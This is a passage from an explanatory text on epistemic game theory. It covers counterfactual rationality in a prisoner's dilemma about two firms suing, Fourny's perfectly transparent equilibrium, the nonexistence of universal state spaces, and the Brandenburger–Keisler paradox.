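Each firm does better by 1 if it sues, whatever the other firm does, but both are better off if neither sues than if both do. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and on the usual assumption a rational firm sues.

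Now suppose that each firm has to discuss its plans with its board. It thinks that a plan to sue has a 10 percent chance of leaking, and that the other firm will sue if it finds out and cooperate otherwise. Suing is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−19) = −1, and cooperating is worth 0. In general, if ε is the chance of a leak, suing is worth r − εp, so a firm should cooperate when εp is greater than r, which here means when the chance of a leak is above 5 percent.

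The model represents this with another selection function, which picks the closest state where a given player uses a different strategy. The firm assigns 90 percent probability to states where its plan wouldn't leak. From each of these, the closest state where it sues is one where the other firm cooperates. From each of the remaining states, it is one where both sue. A player calculates the expected payoff of another strategy from the closest states where she uses it, and she is rational if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff than her own.

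Halpern and Pass also adapt the idea that everyone takes everyone else to be rational. *Common counterfactual belief of rationality* requires every player to be rational and to believe that the others would still be rational if she changed her strategy. She must also believe that the others would still have this belief about everyone else, and so on.

They prove that the strategies compatible with this condition are exactly those that remain after repeatedly deleting *minimax dominated* strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if its highest possible payoff is lower than the lowest possible payoff of some other strategy. For example, suppose two people each announce a whole number from 1 to 3. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, whoever announced the higher one gets an extra half. Announcing 1 always brings 1, and any other number brings at least 1.5,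 so we delete 1. Announcing 2 now always brings 2, and announcing 3 brings at least 2.5, so we also delete 2, leaving only 3.

In the firms' game, neither strategy is deleted. Cooperating may bring 0, more than the −19 that suing may bring, and suing may bring 1, more than the −20 that cooperating may bring. So a firm can rationally do either. If the other player's strategy and beliefs must stay the same when a player changes her strategy, the theorem gives the usual result that only suing survives.

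The theorem is permissive because a strategy survives deletion if *any* suitable beliefs would justify it. A player may believe, for instance, that the others would respond to any change in her strategy in whatever way hurts her most. A strategy that survives may therefore not be sensible for someone with realistic beliefs.

The leak example is persuasive because a leaked plan would affect what the other firm does. But the model also covers a player who thinks her opponent reasons exactly as she does and so would match any change she made, even without a leak. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem will say she is confusing what her choice would cause with what it is evidence for. The model doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the argument for cooperating is only as good as the player's reasons for her counterfactual beliefs.

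One could also object that once plans can leak, the firms are playing a different game with more moves. Halpern and Pass considered writing out this longer game, but they would have had to specify the probability of every leak, and the strategies would have been infinitely long because a firm's response to one leak might also leak. Their selection function lets them keep the original game with its four outcomes.

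### Players who predict each other perfectly

Unlike Halpern and Pass's players, the players in Fourny's *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018) can't be wrong about each other. In every possible world, each player is rational and knows what strategies all the others have chosen. Fourny calls this assumption "outrageously unrealistic", but the firms' problem has a definite answer under it.

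The method deletes whole outcomes rather than strategies. In each round, we find the highest payoff each player can guarantee herself among the remaining outcomes, and delete every outcome that gives some player less than her guaranteed payoff.

| Round | Outcomes left at the start | What a firm can guarantee | Outcomes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | −19, by suing | those where only one firm sues |
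| 2 | both cooperate, or both sue | 0, by cooperating | both sue |

Only mutual cooperation is left. If exactly one outcome remains, it is the *perfectly transparent equilibrium*. No other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Some games have no such equilibrium, because the method deletes every outcome. The method applies only to games where no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

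A firm that cooperates can still ask what would happen if it sued. Every outcome where it sues has been eliminated, so it sues in no possible state. Fourny therefore allows the closest state where it sues to be logically impossible.

The states have levels, which represent how far the players have carried the reasoning. When a player supposes that she changes her strategy, the closest state where she does so is one level lower. At level 1, the players treat everything as possible. If both firms cooperate at a level 2 state, the closest state where one of them sues instead is a level 1 state where both sue, and the firm that switched would get −19. From a level 3 state, the closest state where a firm sues would have to be at level 2. But the reasoning has already excluded suing at level 2, so that state is impossible. Fourny counts a player as rational if no logically possible change of strategy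 would give her more, so the firm is rational to cooperate.

Fourny therefore gives up Nolan's ranking of possible worlds ahead of impossible ones, and the idea that the players would reason perfectly in every situation they can suppose. Fourny conjectures that the players can't all at once be rational in every world, know all the facts and see every logical consequence.

At the higher levels, though, a player needs to do very little to count as rational. The firm counts as rational because it has no possible alternative, yet its lawyers could still file the suit. Fourny would reply that a perfect predictor would have foreseen the suit, so the other firm would not have been cooperating. Horgan reasons the same way about Newcomb's problem. Fourny adds, following Jean-Pierre Dupuy, that the players don't have to be perfect predictors, as long as they believe they are. But a firm that came to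 doubt this belief would have the same reason to sue as before.

### How large can the set of states be?

Ann and Bob's game needed states that neither of them considered possible at state 1. How many states would a model need in order to leave nothing out?

A model of a game needs more than one state for each combination of choices if it is to represent what players might suspect about each other's knowledge. Suppose Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right, at the same time, and each knows only their own choice. With just four states, Bob never knows what Ann has chosen, and Ann always knows that he doesn't. But Ann might suspect that Bob has found out. To represent this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a fifth state where Ann chooses up and Bob knows it, which Ann can't distinguish from the states where she chooses up and he doesn't know. The new model still includes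 assumptions about what Bob knows of Ann's knowledge, and relaxing those may take more states.

*Agreeing on decisions* (Tarbush, 2013) adds states for another reason. Suppose you would take an umbrella if you learned that it was raining, and also if you learned that it was only cloudy. It seems that you would also take one if you knew only that it was one or the other. But if you learn which it is at every state in the model, the model has no state where you know only that. Tarbush therefore adds copies of the states, in which a player knows less than she really does. No player ever considers the copies possible, so they don't change what anyone knows at the original states.

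The ideal would be a *universal space*, a single set of states in which every state of every model has a counterpart with the same basic facts and the same knowledge. Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet proved in 1998 that no universal space exists for knowledge if there are at least two players and at least two ways the basic facts could be.

The difficulty comes from describing knowledge in levels, starting with the basic facts, then what each player knows about them, then what each knows about the others' knowledge, and so on. Even infinitely many levels may not give a complete description. Suppose that D₁, D₂, D₃, … are increasingly detailed descriptions of what Bob knows, each of which includes the one before. Ann may consider each of them possible, but she may or may not consider it possible that they are all true together. Two states can therefore agree at every finite level and still differ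 about that. We then need another level after all the finite ones, and the same problem can arise further up. Heifetz and Samet showed that however far we extend the levels, some model contains states that differ only beyond that point. No set is large enough to be a universal space, because it would have to include all these states.

A modeller can have a set of states that covers every case by replacing "Ann considers it possible" with "Ann gives it this probability". Suppose Ann gives D₁ a probability of 0.6, D₂ 0.55, D₃ 0.525 and so on, approaching 0.5. The standard rules of probability then require her to give exactly 0.5 to the proposition that all the descriptions are true, so her beliefs at the finite levels determine her beliefs at any further level. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal space for probabilistic beliefs in 1985, under some mathematical restrictions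 on the basic facts, and Heifetz and Samet later showed that one exists without those restrictions.

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a different limit in 2006. They say that a player *assumes* something if it is her strongest belief about the other player, the one from which all her other beliefs about that player follow. They ask whether this could be true:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

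Let D be the set of states of Ann's mind in which she believes Bob's assumption is wrong. Suppose that in some state x, Ann is certain that Bob assumes D, and she is right about her own state of mind. If x is in D, then Bob's assumption is true of her, so she doesn't believe it is wrong, and x is not in D. If x is not in D, then Bob's assumption is false of her, so she does believe it is wrong, and x is in D. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such state can exist.

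It follows that every model of this kind has a hole. If the players can use the ordinary logical language in which we describe the model, they can express some statement that is true in at least one state but that one of them never assumes. We could have predicted some gaps by counting, as in Kaplan's paradox, but counting alone doesn't explain why a statement the players can express is missing, because a language has far fewer sentences than an infinite model has sets of states. The proof depends on negation, because D contains the states where Ann thinks Bob is *wrong*. Brandenburger and Keisler found that models without holes exist for some languages that restrict the use of negation.
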